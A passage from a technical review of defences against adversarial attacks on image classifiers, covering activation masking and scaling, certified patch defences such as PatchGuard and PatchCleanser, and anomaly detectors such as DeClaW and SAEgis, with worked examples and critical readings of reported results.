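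| Plain adversarial training | 85.04 | 47.51 | 44.28 | |
| With CAS | 82.45 | 48.93 | 43.40 | −0.88 |
| With CIFS | 80.62 | 49.45 | 43.65 | −0.63 |
| With FSR | 82.78 | 50.05 | 45.92 | +1.64 |
| With A3 | 84.37 | 57.01 | 47.28 | +3.00 |

CAS and CIFS improve the result under PGD by one to two points but worsen it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison with two networks, three image datasets and three kinds of adversarial training, and under AutoAttack both methods did worse than the plain network in all 18 combinations. Yan and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.2 points for CIFS under AutoAttack, but they used only two of its four attacks and 2,000 images. CAS lost 1.3 points even in this easier test.

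AutoAttack does not account for probes, so an attacker who does might lower the figures further. That would hardly matter for these two methods, because they have already lost their advantage.

### Turning channels down instead of off

One explanation for these losses is that a mask discards useful information along with the disturbance. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, separates the activations into a robust and a non-robust part and keeps both. A small additional network is meant to recover useful cues from the non-robust part before FSR recombines the two. In the comparison by Gonçalves and colleagues, FSR did better than the plain network under AutoAttack in 14 of the 18 combinations and worse in the other four.

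Their own method, Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), needs much less extra machinery. It selects channels with a learned mask, but the mask only decides how far to turn each channel down. Let s₁ be the total size of the activations in the layer and s₂ the part that comes from the selected channels. A3 computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the total is 1,000 and the selected channels contribute 500, f is 0.90, so the selected channels keep 10% of their activation and the others 90%. If they contribute only 100, f is 0.67, and the two groups keep 33% and 67%. The more of the activity the selected channels account for, the harder A3 suppresses them, and it never removes them completely unless they account for all of it.

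During training, the network also computes an amplified copy, multiplying the selected channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. One part of the training objective penalises the network when the amplified copy has a lower error than the attenuated one. Another part pulls the attenuated copy's class scores for attacked and clean pictures together and pushes them away from the amplified copy's scores. The network thus learns to gather harmful activity into channels that the scaling suppresses. After training, it computes only the attenuated copy.

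Gonçalves and colleagues also took one network trained with A3 and changed only what it did with the selected channels when classifying pictures:

| Treatment of the selected channels | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone (no scaling anywhere) | 85.11 | 48.87 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Deleted | 85.04 | 48.27 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| Turned down by A3 | 84.37 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 |
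| Kept, with all others deleted | 32.40 | 19.26 | 16.34 | 15.13 |

The channels the mask selects carry little information about the label on their own, which suggests that it separates the channels well. Deleting them still makes the network slightly less robust than leaving them alone, while scaling them down makes it slightly more robust. This supports scaling over deletion, though the difference under AutoAttack is only 0.7 points.

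The table also shows that most of the three-point gain comes from what the network learned during training. With the scaling switched off, the network still has 46.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.28% for plain adversarial training. That difference accounts for about 2.4 points, and changing activations during classification adds about 0.6. Adding a mask to a finished network would probably give a gain closer to 0.6 points.

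The scaling adds eight points under PGD but less than one under Carlini-Wagner or AutoAttack, most likely because it interferes with the particular measure of error that PGD follows. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for hidden gradients. Accuracy fell as the attack took more steps or used a larger bound, and Square Attack was weaker than the attacks that use the gradient. These are good signs, and A3 beat the plain network under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. But the study included no attack designed around A3, so its three-point gain is best read as an upper limit.

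### Nine defences that adjust to each picture

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) shows how much difference an informed attacker can make. It re-tests nine published defences that do extra computation on each incoming picture. Some clean up the picture before it reaches the classifier, and others adjust the classifier or its activations. The attacker had full access to the defence, including any additional networks, but not to the random numbers it used.

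All nine papers overstated their defence's robust accuracy, by 5 to 52 points. Four of the defences weakened a network that was already robust, and one made no difference. The other four improved on the networks they were added to, but those networks had little or no robustness to begin with, and the best of the four reached 33.7% robust accuracy. The defences required 2 to 518 times as much computation as ordinary classification.

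One of the nine defences is similar to repairing anomalous activations. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021) assumes that the activations of an attacked picture drift further from normal at each layer, so it builds a compact description of normal activations for each layer. The defence searches for small corrections that bring a picture's activations closer to this description, then lets the network finish. At a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, the paper reported that the defence raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 34.5%. Under the informed attack, accuracy fell to 5.6%. Making activations look normal again was evidently not enough to recover the right label, so other repairs that rely only on how unusual an activation is may fail too.

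The review also found a flaw in how SODEF, another of the nine, had been tested. SODEF passes a robust classifier's activations through a layer designed to dampen small disturbances. Its designers had attacked the underlying classifier with AutoAttack and run SODEF on the resulting pictures. But AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, and it often fails on a robust classifier, so most of those pictures were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% on such a set. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the most damaging version of every picture, whether or not it had fooled the classifier, the score fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the classifier scored without SODEF.

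### Masking by provisional label

Kulkarni and Weng designed Interpretability-Guided Defense (2024) with this review in mind. Of the defences in this section, it comes closest to masking an already trained network and keeping the gain in robustness under strong attack. It builds on their finding that successful attacks shift activity from units important to the right class to units important to a wrong one. Limiting the network to the units important to the right class should make this shift less damaging.

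The developer first ranks the units of one layer by their importance to each class, which has to happen only once per network. The more accurate method switches off one unit at a time and measures how much the class score falls:

importance of unit j to class c = average over pictures of class c of [score for c − score for c with unit j switched off]

This takes about 28 minutes for 512 units, while a method using CLIP takes about two minutes. CLIP is a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text, and the method uses it to look for units whose activations rise and fall with the match between the pictures and the class name. For CIFAR-10, the defence keeps the top 50 of the layer's 512 or 640 units for each class.

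The network processes each picture twice. The first pass adds a little random noise to the picture and produces a provisional label. The second pass classifies the picture without noise, but masks every unit in the chosen layer that is not among the top 50 for the provisional label. The mask is actually a weighted mix over all classes, which keeps it smooth and the gradient usable. But a class that leads the others by 0.1 in score gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so in practice the top class alone determines the mask.

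The provisional label is the weak point. If it is wrong, the mask keeps the units that support the wrong class. Kulkarni and Weng therefore combined nine attacks and counted a picture as correctly classified only if none of them succeeded. Three of the attacks targeted the defended system. The other six targeted the original network, since a picture that fools that network tends to produce a wrong provisional label too. Following Croce and colleagues, they made sure the attacks returned altered pictures even when they failed.

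Using the ranking to switch off units raised this worst-case accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points at 8/255 across six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most about half a point. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it raised worst-case accuracy by about 0.9 points. SODEF and two other defences from the review, tested in the same way on three of the CIFAR-10 models, changed the result by between −0.4 and +0.5 points. Interpretability-Guided Defense doubles the computation, and none of the nine defences in the review requires less.

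Kulkarni and Weng removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used a large network that they had not trained themselves, and the figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Second-pass mask | Noise in first pass | Clean | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | no | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| None, noise only | yes | 84.93 | 56.19 | 56.14 |
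| 50 random units per class | yes | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| Top 50 by CLIP | no | 85.09 | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| Top 50 by CLIP | yes | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |
| Top 50 by switching off | no | 85.33 | 58.59 | 56.12 |
| Top 50 by switching off | yes | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |

Without noise, masking does not improve worst-case accuracy, which is 56.12% with or without the mask. An attack that fools the original network also fools the first pass, and the second pass then repeats the error. AutoAttack, the standard test, misses this because it attacks the defended system as a whole. It shows a gain of two to three points from masking, so anyone relying on it alone would wrongly conclude that masking works by itself.

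Adding noise alone doesn't help either, and neither does adding noise while masking randomly chosen units, so the ranking matters. It is less clear why the combination works. An attacked picture often lies close to the boundary with its original class, so noise can change the provisional label back to the right one, but it can also make a correct label wrong. Perhaps the second pass, which uses the picture without noise, keeps more of the corrections than of the new mistakes.

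The last figure in the table looks too high. Accuracy under the worst of nine attacks can't exceed accuracy under any one of them, and Kulkarni and Weng report 57.32% for one of the nine on this system. If 57.32% is right, the gain is at most 1.2 points instead of 1.8.

Some results also suggest that noise makes the attacker's search harder, as it did in stochastic activation pruning. On one ResNet-18, a black-box attack called RayS, which sees only the predicted label, lowered the original network's accuracy from 80.23% to 56.74%, but lowered the defended system's only from 79.85% to 79.80% when run directly against it. It seems unlikely that the defence had removed nearly all the examples RayS could find. More generally, the attacks made against the original network did more damage than those made against the defended one, which was the warning sign in 2018. To their credit, Kulkarni and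 Weng included these attacks, and they found no obvious problem when they tested the gradients. But the defence's own designers ran all these tests, and an attack that handled the noise better could well remove part of a gain this small.

A better starting network helps more than the mask. The strongest system in the CIFAR-10 tests had a worst-case accuracy of 59.4%, of which the mask contributed 1.7 points. The leading model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% without a mask, although that figure covers only AutoAttack.

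### Robust networks and deep layers

All the gains that survived strong attacks were on top of adversarial training. Attempts to make an ordinary network robust by changing its activations ended at 0.1% accuracy for stochastic activation pruning and 5.6% for the closed-loop corrections. Speakman and colleagues found their interference pattern in an ordinary network, so their masking proposal would naturally apply there. The ten-channel mask of Xu and colleagues left an ordinary ResNet-152 with 33.6% accuracy, but it predates AutoAttack, and that result came from PGD alone.

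The top-two figures from Yan and colleagues suggest why adversarial training matters so much. After an attack on an adversarially trained network, the right class is often just behind the wrong one, so suppressing some of the wrong class's support can reverse their order. In an ordinary network, an attack can usually push the wrong class far ahead, which may leave too little evidence for the right class for any mask to uncover.

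The successful masks also act late in the network. Kulkarni and Weng tested their defence at four depths, and it worked best in the deepest block. In shallower blocks it greatly reduced accuracy on clean pictures, and robust accuracy fell too. Yan and colleagues likewise found that CIFS improved robustness more in the last block of ResNet-18 (45.95% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps) than in the block before (44.81%, practically the same as without CIFS), and most when used in both. The 2018 proposal was instead to mask an early layer such as Pool 1.

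A3 follows this pattern less closely. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 with A3 in its first block kept 47.02% accuracy, almost as much as with A3 in the fourth (47.28%) and more than with A3 in the third (44.75%). In a larger network, A3 in the first block lowered accuracy from the plain version's 48.18% to 42.55%, while A3 in either the second or third block raised it to about 51.7%.

Deep layers probably have an advantage partly because of how these defences choose units. CIFS and Interpretability-Guided Defense both choose units according to which class they support. This is much clearer near the output, where a unit may respond mainly to cats, than near the input, where units respond to edges and colours that every class shares. A subset scan tests only whether units are unusually active, which makes sense at any depth. The poor results in shallow layers are therefore evidence against masking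 by class there, but weaker evidence against masking the units that a scan would select.

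## Masking with a guarantee when the attack is confined to a patch

The previous section covered masks against perturbations that change every pixel slightly. In a patch attack, the attacker chooses a small region of the picture and can give its pixels any values, but can't change anything outside it. A sticker on a stop sign is the usual example. Researchers normally assume a single square patch that covers 1% to 3% of the picture and can sit anywhere, even on top of the object.

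Patches are very effective against ordinary networks. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the picture, and it mislabelled 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. But masking is better suited to patches than to whole-image perturbations, because the damaged area has a known maximum size. A mask that covers the patch leaves the clean picture with a piece missing. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but a program can check every possible position.

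The defender can therefore certify a picture by proving that its label stays correct whatever the patch contains and wherever it sits. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures with such a proof, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Limiting how many features a patch can touch

Of the certified defenses, PatchGuard is the most similar to the 2018 proposal because it masks activations inside the network. It first limits how far a patch's influence can spread. A feature's receptive field is the region of the picture that affects it. In ResNet-50, the receptive fields of the last convolutional layer are 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture, so even a small patch lies within most of them. PatchGuard instead uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with receptive fields only 17 pixels wide. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, BagNet produces a grid of 26 by 26 positions.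 At each position it scores every class using only that position's receptive field, then it sums each class's scores over the grid.

A patch p pixels wide can then affect a square of at most w by w positions, where

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

Here r is the width of a receptive field, s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 2% of the picture is about 32 pixels wide. With r = 17 and s = 8, w is 6, so the patch can affect at most 36 of the 676 positions.

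For each class, the defence then does the following:

1. It sets negative scores to zero, so that an attacker can't sink the right class with a few hugely negative ones.
2. It slides a window of w by w positions over the grid and finds where the class's scores add up to the most.
3. It masks that window and adds up the remaining scores.

The class with the highest remaining total becomes the label.

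With this mask, the attacker gains little from the patch. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch, and e the evidence inside it, which the attacker controls. The mask removes the window with the most evidence, so it removes at least e from the total of t + e and leaves at most t. This bound holds whether e is large enough to draw the mask onto the patch or small enough for the mask to fall elsewhere.

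### A worked example

Suppose the grid has 4 by 4 positions and a patch can affect a 2 by 2 square. The picture shows a cat, and each cell gives the score for "cat" followed by the score for "dog".

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

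Without an attack, "cat" totals 28 and "dog" totals 4. An attacker puts a patch over the centre, which lowers the four cat scores there to zero and raises the dog scores to 20 each. An undefended network now has 12 for "cat" and 84 for "dog". PatchGuard masks the centre for "dog", which leaves 4. For "cat" it masks the highest-scoring remaining window, a corner that totals 3, which leaves 9, so the label is still "cat".

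To certify the picture, the program also has to rule out every other patch. There are nine possible positions, but symmetry reduces them to three cases. In each case, the program assumes that the patch removes all the cat evidence it touches and that PatchGuard then masks the window with the most remaining cat evidence.

| Patch position | Cat evidence outside the patch | Cat after masking, at least | Dog after masking, at most |
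|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Any corner | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| Middle of any side | 18 | 8 | 4 |

"Cat" wins in every row, so no patch of this size can change the label. If the corner scores for "dog" were 3 instead of 1, the clean picture would still get the right label, by 12 to 9. But a patch in the middle of a side could leave "dog" with 12 and "cat" with 8, so the program would not issue the certificate.

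PatchGuard avoids two problems that made masking risky in earlier sections. It computes a class's total by summing local scores, so a large local score always contributes a lot to the total. The size of the mask also depends only on the patch, whereas a subset scan may flag a third of the network on a clean picture. PatchGuard can therefore mask a window on every picture, attacked or not. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this masking lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.5 points.

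The small receptive fields lower clean accuracy much more than the mask does. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard has 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy. BagNet without the mask has 56.5% clean accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet.

### Masking pixels twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this loss by masking the picture itself, so it works with any classifier. It uses 36 overlapping square masks, spaced so that at least one completely covers any patch of the assumed size. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture.

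In the first round, the program classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they differ, a patch may be present, in which case at least one copy is free of it. The most common label may well be the attacker's, so the program tests each minority label in a second round. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, the program returns it. If no minority label passes, it returns the most common one.

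The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself, which makes 666 combinations. Suppose it does, and an attacker then adds a patch:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the copy whose mask covers the patch gets the right one.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the right label.
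- If the most common label is wrong, the right label is in the minority. It passes the second round, because once a mask has covered the patch, every second mask also leaves a correctly labelled picture.

With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer. Its certified accuracy is 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The main drawback is computation time, about 0.67 seconds per picture. Using fewer, larger masks cuts this to 0.08 seconds but lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%.

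Xiang and colleagues also compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that detects attacks but does not recover the correct label. Minority Reports could certify detection on up to 74.3% of pictures. But when both methods had a clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports certified detection on roughly 60% of pictures, and PatchCleanser certified the correct label on about the same share.

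### Certified accuracy since then

Later work has changed the training, the number of masks and what the certificate covers. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) introduced Greedy Cutout, which trains the classifier on pictures masked where it causes the most trouble. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets a developer trade certified accuracy, clean accuracy and speed against each other. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside its own defence, and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version with a single round of masks. The table gives percentages for ImageNet with a square patch covering about 2% of the picture.

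| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 (proof incomplete) |

The CertMask figure would be a large advance, but the paper's theorems don't fully support it. They prove that at least six masks cover any patch, but not that the program then returns the right label. When the masked copies disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does. Suppose the six copies without the patch get the right label, a seventh that still shows part of the patch also gets it, and all the others share one wrong label. No label appears exactly six times, so the program returns the most common one, which is wrong. The single round doesn't necessarily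 take less computation either. By the paper's formula, it would use 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations.

MRCert has lower certified accuracy because it is designed to guarantee more. The other certificates apply to clean test pictures with known labels, but a deployed system may receive a picture that already has a patch. Zhou and colleagues proved that PatchCleanser's check can't certify such a picture. Without a known label, the check requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked picture. If the patch has fooled the classifier, the mask that covers it restores the right label, and the check fails. MRCert instead looks for one mask after which adding any three more doesn't change the label. The first mask removes the existing patch, and the others allow for a second one.

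Zhou and colleagues put 32-pixel patches on 500 ImageNet photographs, and every patched photograph fooled the undefended classifier. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2% of them and MRCert for 49.0%. But MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8%, and PatchCURE for none, so a user has to choose between getting more right answers and knowing which answers to trust.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on what the pictures show. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training on signs covered with pairs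 of the defence's own masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. Without this training, PatchCleanser slightly reduced accuracy against actual patches. A ResNet-50 labelled 76.6% of the attacked signs correctly on its own, 74.6% with PatchCleanser, and 85.7% with PatchCleanser and the new training.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends the same approach to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question and certifying each answer individually.

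### Masking without knowing the size of the patch

All these certificates require the defender to assume a maximum patch size. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement but provides no guarantee. It assumes that a patch strongly activates the features that matter most to the classifier's answer.

The method uses CRAFT, a tool that breaks a layer's activations down into recurring patterns called concepts. For each class, the developer collects reference pictures, extracts the concepts and ranks them by how much they affect the prediction. For each new picture, the program takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class, maps where each is active, and blurs the 5% of pixels with the highest activation in each map. The classifier then labels the blurred picture. When a picture has been attacked, the predicted class is usually the attacker's,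 so the program blurs the evidence for the wrong answer.

The results are empirical. Mehrotra and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, using only attacked pictures that had fooled the undefended classifier.

| Defence | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Based Masking | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| PatchCleanser with fewer masks | 96.9 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 |

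These attacks were fixed, and the method wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about it. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might design a patch that manipulates the concept activations. The attacker could, for example, try to spread the patch's influence over concepts that the program doesn't blur. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences for systems that locate objects in pictures and found that attacks designed around the defences substantially bypassed them.

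The comparison also seems to have put PatchCleanser at a disadvantage. Mehrotra and colleagues reduced its masks from six to three per side, so each mask was larger and hid more of the picture. With six masks per side and a ResNet trained on partly covered pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 94.4% of ImageNette pictures against every possible 2% patch. That is higher than the 91.2% measured against particular patches in this comparison, although the classifiers and test pictures differ.

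### What the guarantee assumes

A certificate holds only if the attacker changes nothing outside a single patch no larger than the assumed size. These limits can be relaxed, but fewer pictures are then certified. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of the same area. It certified 63.2% against one 2% patch and 45.8% against two 1% patches. Larger patches also lower the figure, to 46.1% when the patch is 64 pixels wide and 20.5% when it is 112 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the picture.

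If a perturbation covers the whole picture, PatchCleanser would need a mask as large as the picture to be sure of removing every changed pixel. Even with an assumed patch of 192 by 192 pixels, its accuracy on clean pictures falls to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. PatchGuard's window would cover the entire grid and leave every class with a score of zero.

These masking certificates assume a limit on where pixels change, but not on how much. Whole-image attackers can change every pixel, but only slightly, so a certificate against them has to show that small changes to all the pixels can't shift the class scores far enough to change the predicted class. The certified classifiers in Tramèr's comparison have guarantees against whole-image attacks.

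A certificate like PatchGuard's for the masking that Speakman and colleagues proposed would require a proven limit on which units an attack can disturb. Small receptive fields limit which units a patch can reach, but a whole-image perturbation can reach every unit that responds to the picture. A subset scan doesn't establish such a limit, because an attack may also have disturbed units that look normal.

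## Second-stage classifiers tested on known attacks

Training a second-stage classifier, the other proposal from 2018, requires weaker assumptions than masking. The classifier works as long as attacked inputs produce a different pattern of abnormal activity from clean ones, and it can learn the difference from labelled examples. It doesn't have to identify the units that cause an error. Researchers have since built several such classifiers, and most of the evidence on them comes from fixed attacks.

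### DeClaW: counting abnormal activations

The design closest to the 2018 idea is DeClaW, which Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*. Speakman and colleagues had suggested counting anomalous units in each of several layers. DeClaW reads a single layer near the end of a 32-layer network, where a CIFAR-10 picture produces 640 channels of 8 by 8 values, or 40,960 in total. It compares each value with what is normal for its channel:

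z = (activation − the channel's usual mean) / the channel's usual standard deviation

DeClaW then sorts the scores into a left tail (z of −1 or less), a right tail (z of 1 or more) and a centre. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 32% of them, or 13,000 values, would fall in the tails even on an ordinary picture, so it looks at how many scores are in each tail and how far out they lie.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the layer has only ten values, with these scores before and after an attack:

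- Clean: −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1
- Attacked: −1.6, −1.3, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 1.5, 2.1

The last score belongs to a channel with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, where the attack raised the activation from 2.55 to 3.05. Eight of DeClaW's features, or the numbers behind them, are then:

| Feature | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the left tail | 1 | 2 |
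| Scores in the right tail | 1 | 3 |
| Share of scores in either tail | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (Right count − left count) / all scores | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the left tail | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Sum of the right tail | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Sum of the centre | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average score in the tails | −0.05 | 0.38 |

Each feature can miss some effects of an attack. If an attack widened both tails equally, the average score in the tails would stay near zero, but the share of scores in the tails would rise. A subset scan for high activations would miss the left tail.

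DeClaW computes 25 features of this type. Under the paper's formulas, all of them can be calculated from five numbers: the two tail counts and the three sums. Another 25 features record which of the first 25 are unusually high or low for a clean picture. Most of the rest compare a 23-bar histogram of the scores with the average histogram for clean pictures, and a few come from standard statistical tests or from the nearest labelled examples. DeClaW uses 176 features in total, while an earlier detector that takes a layer's activations directly as input uses about 16,000.

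With this saving, DeClaW's features no longer show which units were abnormal, because the ten scores above would give the same table in any order. A masking defence therefore can't use them to choose which units to switch off.

### Naming the attack

A small neural network takes the 176 features and labels the picture as clean or as the product of one of 11 attacks. Manohar-Alers and colleagues made the attacks with the default settings of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. On CIFAR-10, DeClaW flagged 96% of attacked pictures and passed 93% of clean ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it flagged 88% and passed 79% without any tuning. The false alarm rates, 7% and 21%, are both higher than the 5% at which most alarms were false in the earlier base-rate calculation.

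DeClaW often confused similar attacks, so the researchers merged the 11 attacks into six groups. It then identified the right group, or a clean picture, about 93% of the time. The groups don't correspond neatly to how the attacks work. One contains six of the 11, including Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the gradient-free Square Attack, while BIM and PGD, which are nearly the same method, are in separate groups.

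All 11 attacks appeared in both the training and the test data, so the results don't show how DeClaW handles a new attack. The attacked examples also came from the same 10,000 pictures. The paper doesn't mention keeping all versions of a picture on the same side of the split, so the test data may have included pictures used in training under another attack.

Manohar-Alers and colleagues state that DeClaW still needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that a company could keep it hidden, and that copying it would require both the training data and full access to the classifier. Such secrecy would make an attack harder, but it doesn't show that the features are hard to fake.

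The toy example suggests how an attacker might try to evade detection. Moving three of the attacked scores (−1.3, 1.2 and 1.5) back to −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 leaves one score in each tail, as in the clean picture. The sums of the tails would still differ, but by much less. An experiment would be needed to find out whether a real picture could do this and still fool the classifier. A fixed attack can't settle the question because it wasn't generated to evade detection.

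When DeClaW detects an attack, it only reports the type. Its designers hoped this would lead to countermeasures for specific attacks, which they left to future work. One candidate is the repair by Morimoto and colleagues, which attacks a flagged picture a second time. It worked well on attacks that stop just past the decision boundary but badly on some large FGSM perturbations. DeClaW puts FGSM in a group of its own, so a system could in principle repair most flagged pictures and reject those it identifies as FGSM. Nobody seems to have tried combining the two.

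### Sparse-autoencoder features in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, and an attack on one typically alters a picture so that the model describes something else. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduced SAEgis, a detector for these attacks, and tested it on the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The list has 32,768 features, and 64 are active for each patch of the picture.

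The autoencoder learns from 500,000 ordinary samples, with no attacks among them. The developers then run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model and score every feature on every picture:

score = highest activation on any patch × ln(1 + number of patches where the feature is active)

A feature that peaks at 3 and is active on 20 patches scores 3 × ln(21), or about 9.1. The developers keep the 256 features whose average score rises most between clean and attacked pictures. For a new picture, SAEgis counts how many of these are active on an average patch. It flags the picture if the count exceeds a threshold that only 2% of a separate set of clean pictures exceeded. This is about as simple as a second-stage classifier can be, since it uses attacked pictures only to choose which features to count. Ten attacked pictures were enough for fairly good detection.

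The developers also tried to detect attacks using the autoencoder's total reconstruction error, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked pictures. The signal was in particular features, so a measure of overall abnormality did not capture it.

The tests of SAEgis used two collections of everyday photographs and one of medical images, with 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures per test. The table compares SAEgis with a simpler detector that uses ordinary activations from the same layers, and with PIP, an earlier method that classifies the model's attention patterns while it answers an irrelevant question. Each cell gives the percentage of attacked pictures caught, then the percentage of clean pictures flagged, calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall. The target false-alarm rate was 2%.

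| Detector | Same kind of picture and attack | New kind of picture | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 89.9 / 1.7 | 85.3 / 7.5 | 40.7 / 2.0 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0 / 2.2 | 96.2 / 7.8 | 95.8 / 1.3 |
| Ordinary activations, one layer | 88.4 / 1.6 | 92.5 / 59.0 | 43.0 / 1.7 |
| Ordinary activations, three layers | 98.6 / 2.4 | 99.9 / 47.4 | 96.8 / 0.7 |
| PIP | 92.4 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 2.0 | 83.2 / 2.0 |

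New kinds of pictures caused a different problem from new attacks. False alarms rose because the threshold no longer fitted. A detector using ordinary activations flagged about half of all clean pictures. SAEgis raised far fewer false alarms on average, but in the worst case, with features and threshold chosen on medical images, it flagged 22 of 100 clean photographs. A developer could probably fix part of this by resetting the threshold, which requires only clean pictures of the new kind.

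When the attack changed, false alarms stayed low, but the single-layer detectors missed more than half of the attacked pictures. That layer is where the vision part of the model passes its results to the language part. Adding two early vision layers almost completely solved the problem, with or without the autoencoder, probably because early layers respond to edges and fine texture. All the attacks disturb these in similar ways, while their effects deeper in the network differ more. At the first vision layer, the attacks shared many of their 256 features, and the overlap between the training attack and the new ones shrank with depth.

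The result for new attacks is somewhat weaker than it looks. The features came from one older attack, and the two newer attacks used for testing activated almost the same features as each other, so this is closer to a test on one new attack than on two. The developers had also used one of the newer attacks to help choose the three layers. They did not test SAEgis against an attacker who knew about it, and it does nothing more with a picture after flagging it.

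### How much detectors lose on unseen attacks

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) measured the effect of a new attack more directly in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. They trained each of three detectors twice, once on the attack used in the test and once on FGSM alone. Their own "transport" detector records how far and in what direction each block of layers moves the activations, and passes these numbers to a standard classifier. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far activations lie from their usual distribution. The third uses only statistics of the picture itself. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the results for training on the test attack first. Half of the test pictures were attacked, so guessing gives 50%.

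| Test attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | Picture statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 97.5 → 96.0 | 86.8 → 77.2 | 95.0 → 93.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.0 → 93.2 | 85.6 → 79.9 | 93.9 → 50.8 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 → 91.0 | 91.5 → 80.1 | 99.8 → 51.4 |
| AutoAttack | 88.9 → 85.1 | 80.5 → 72.1 | 88.8 → 51.8 |

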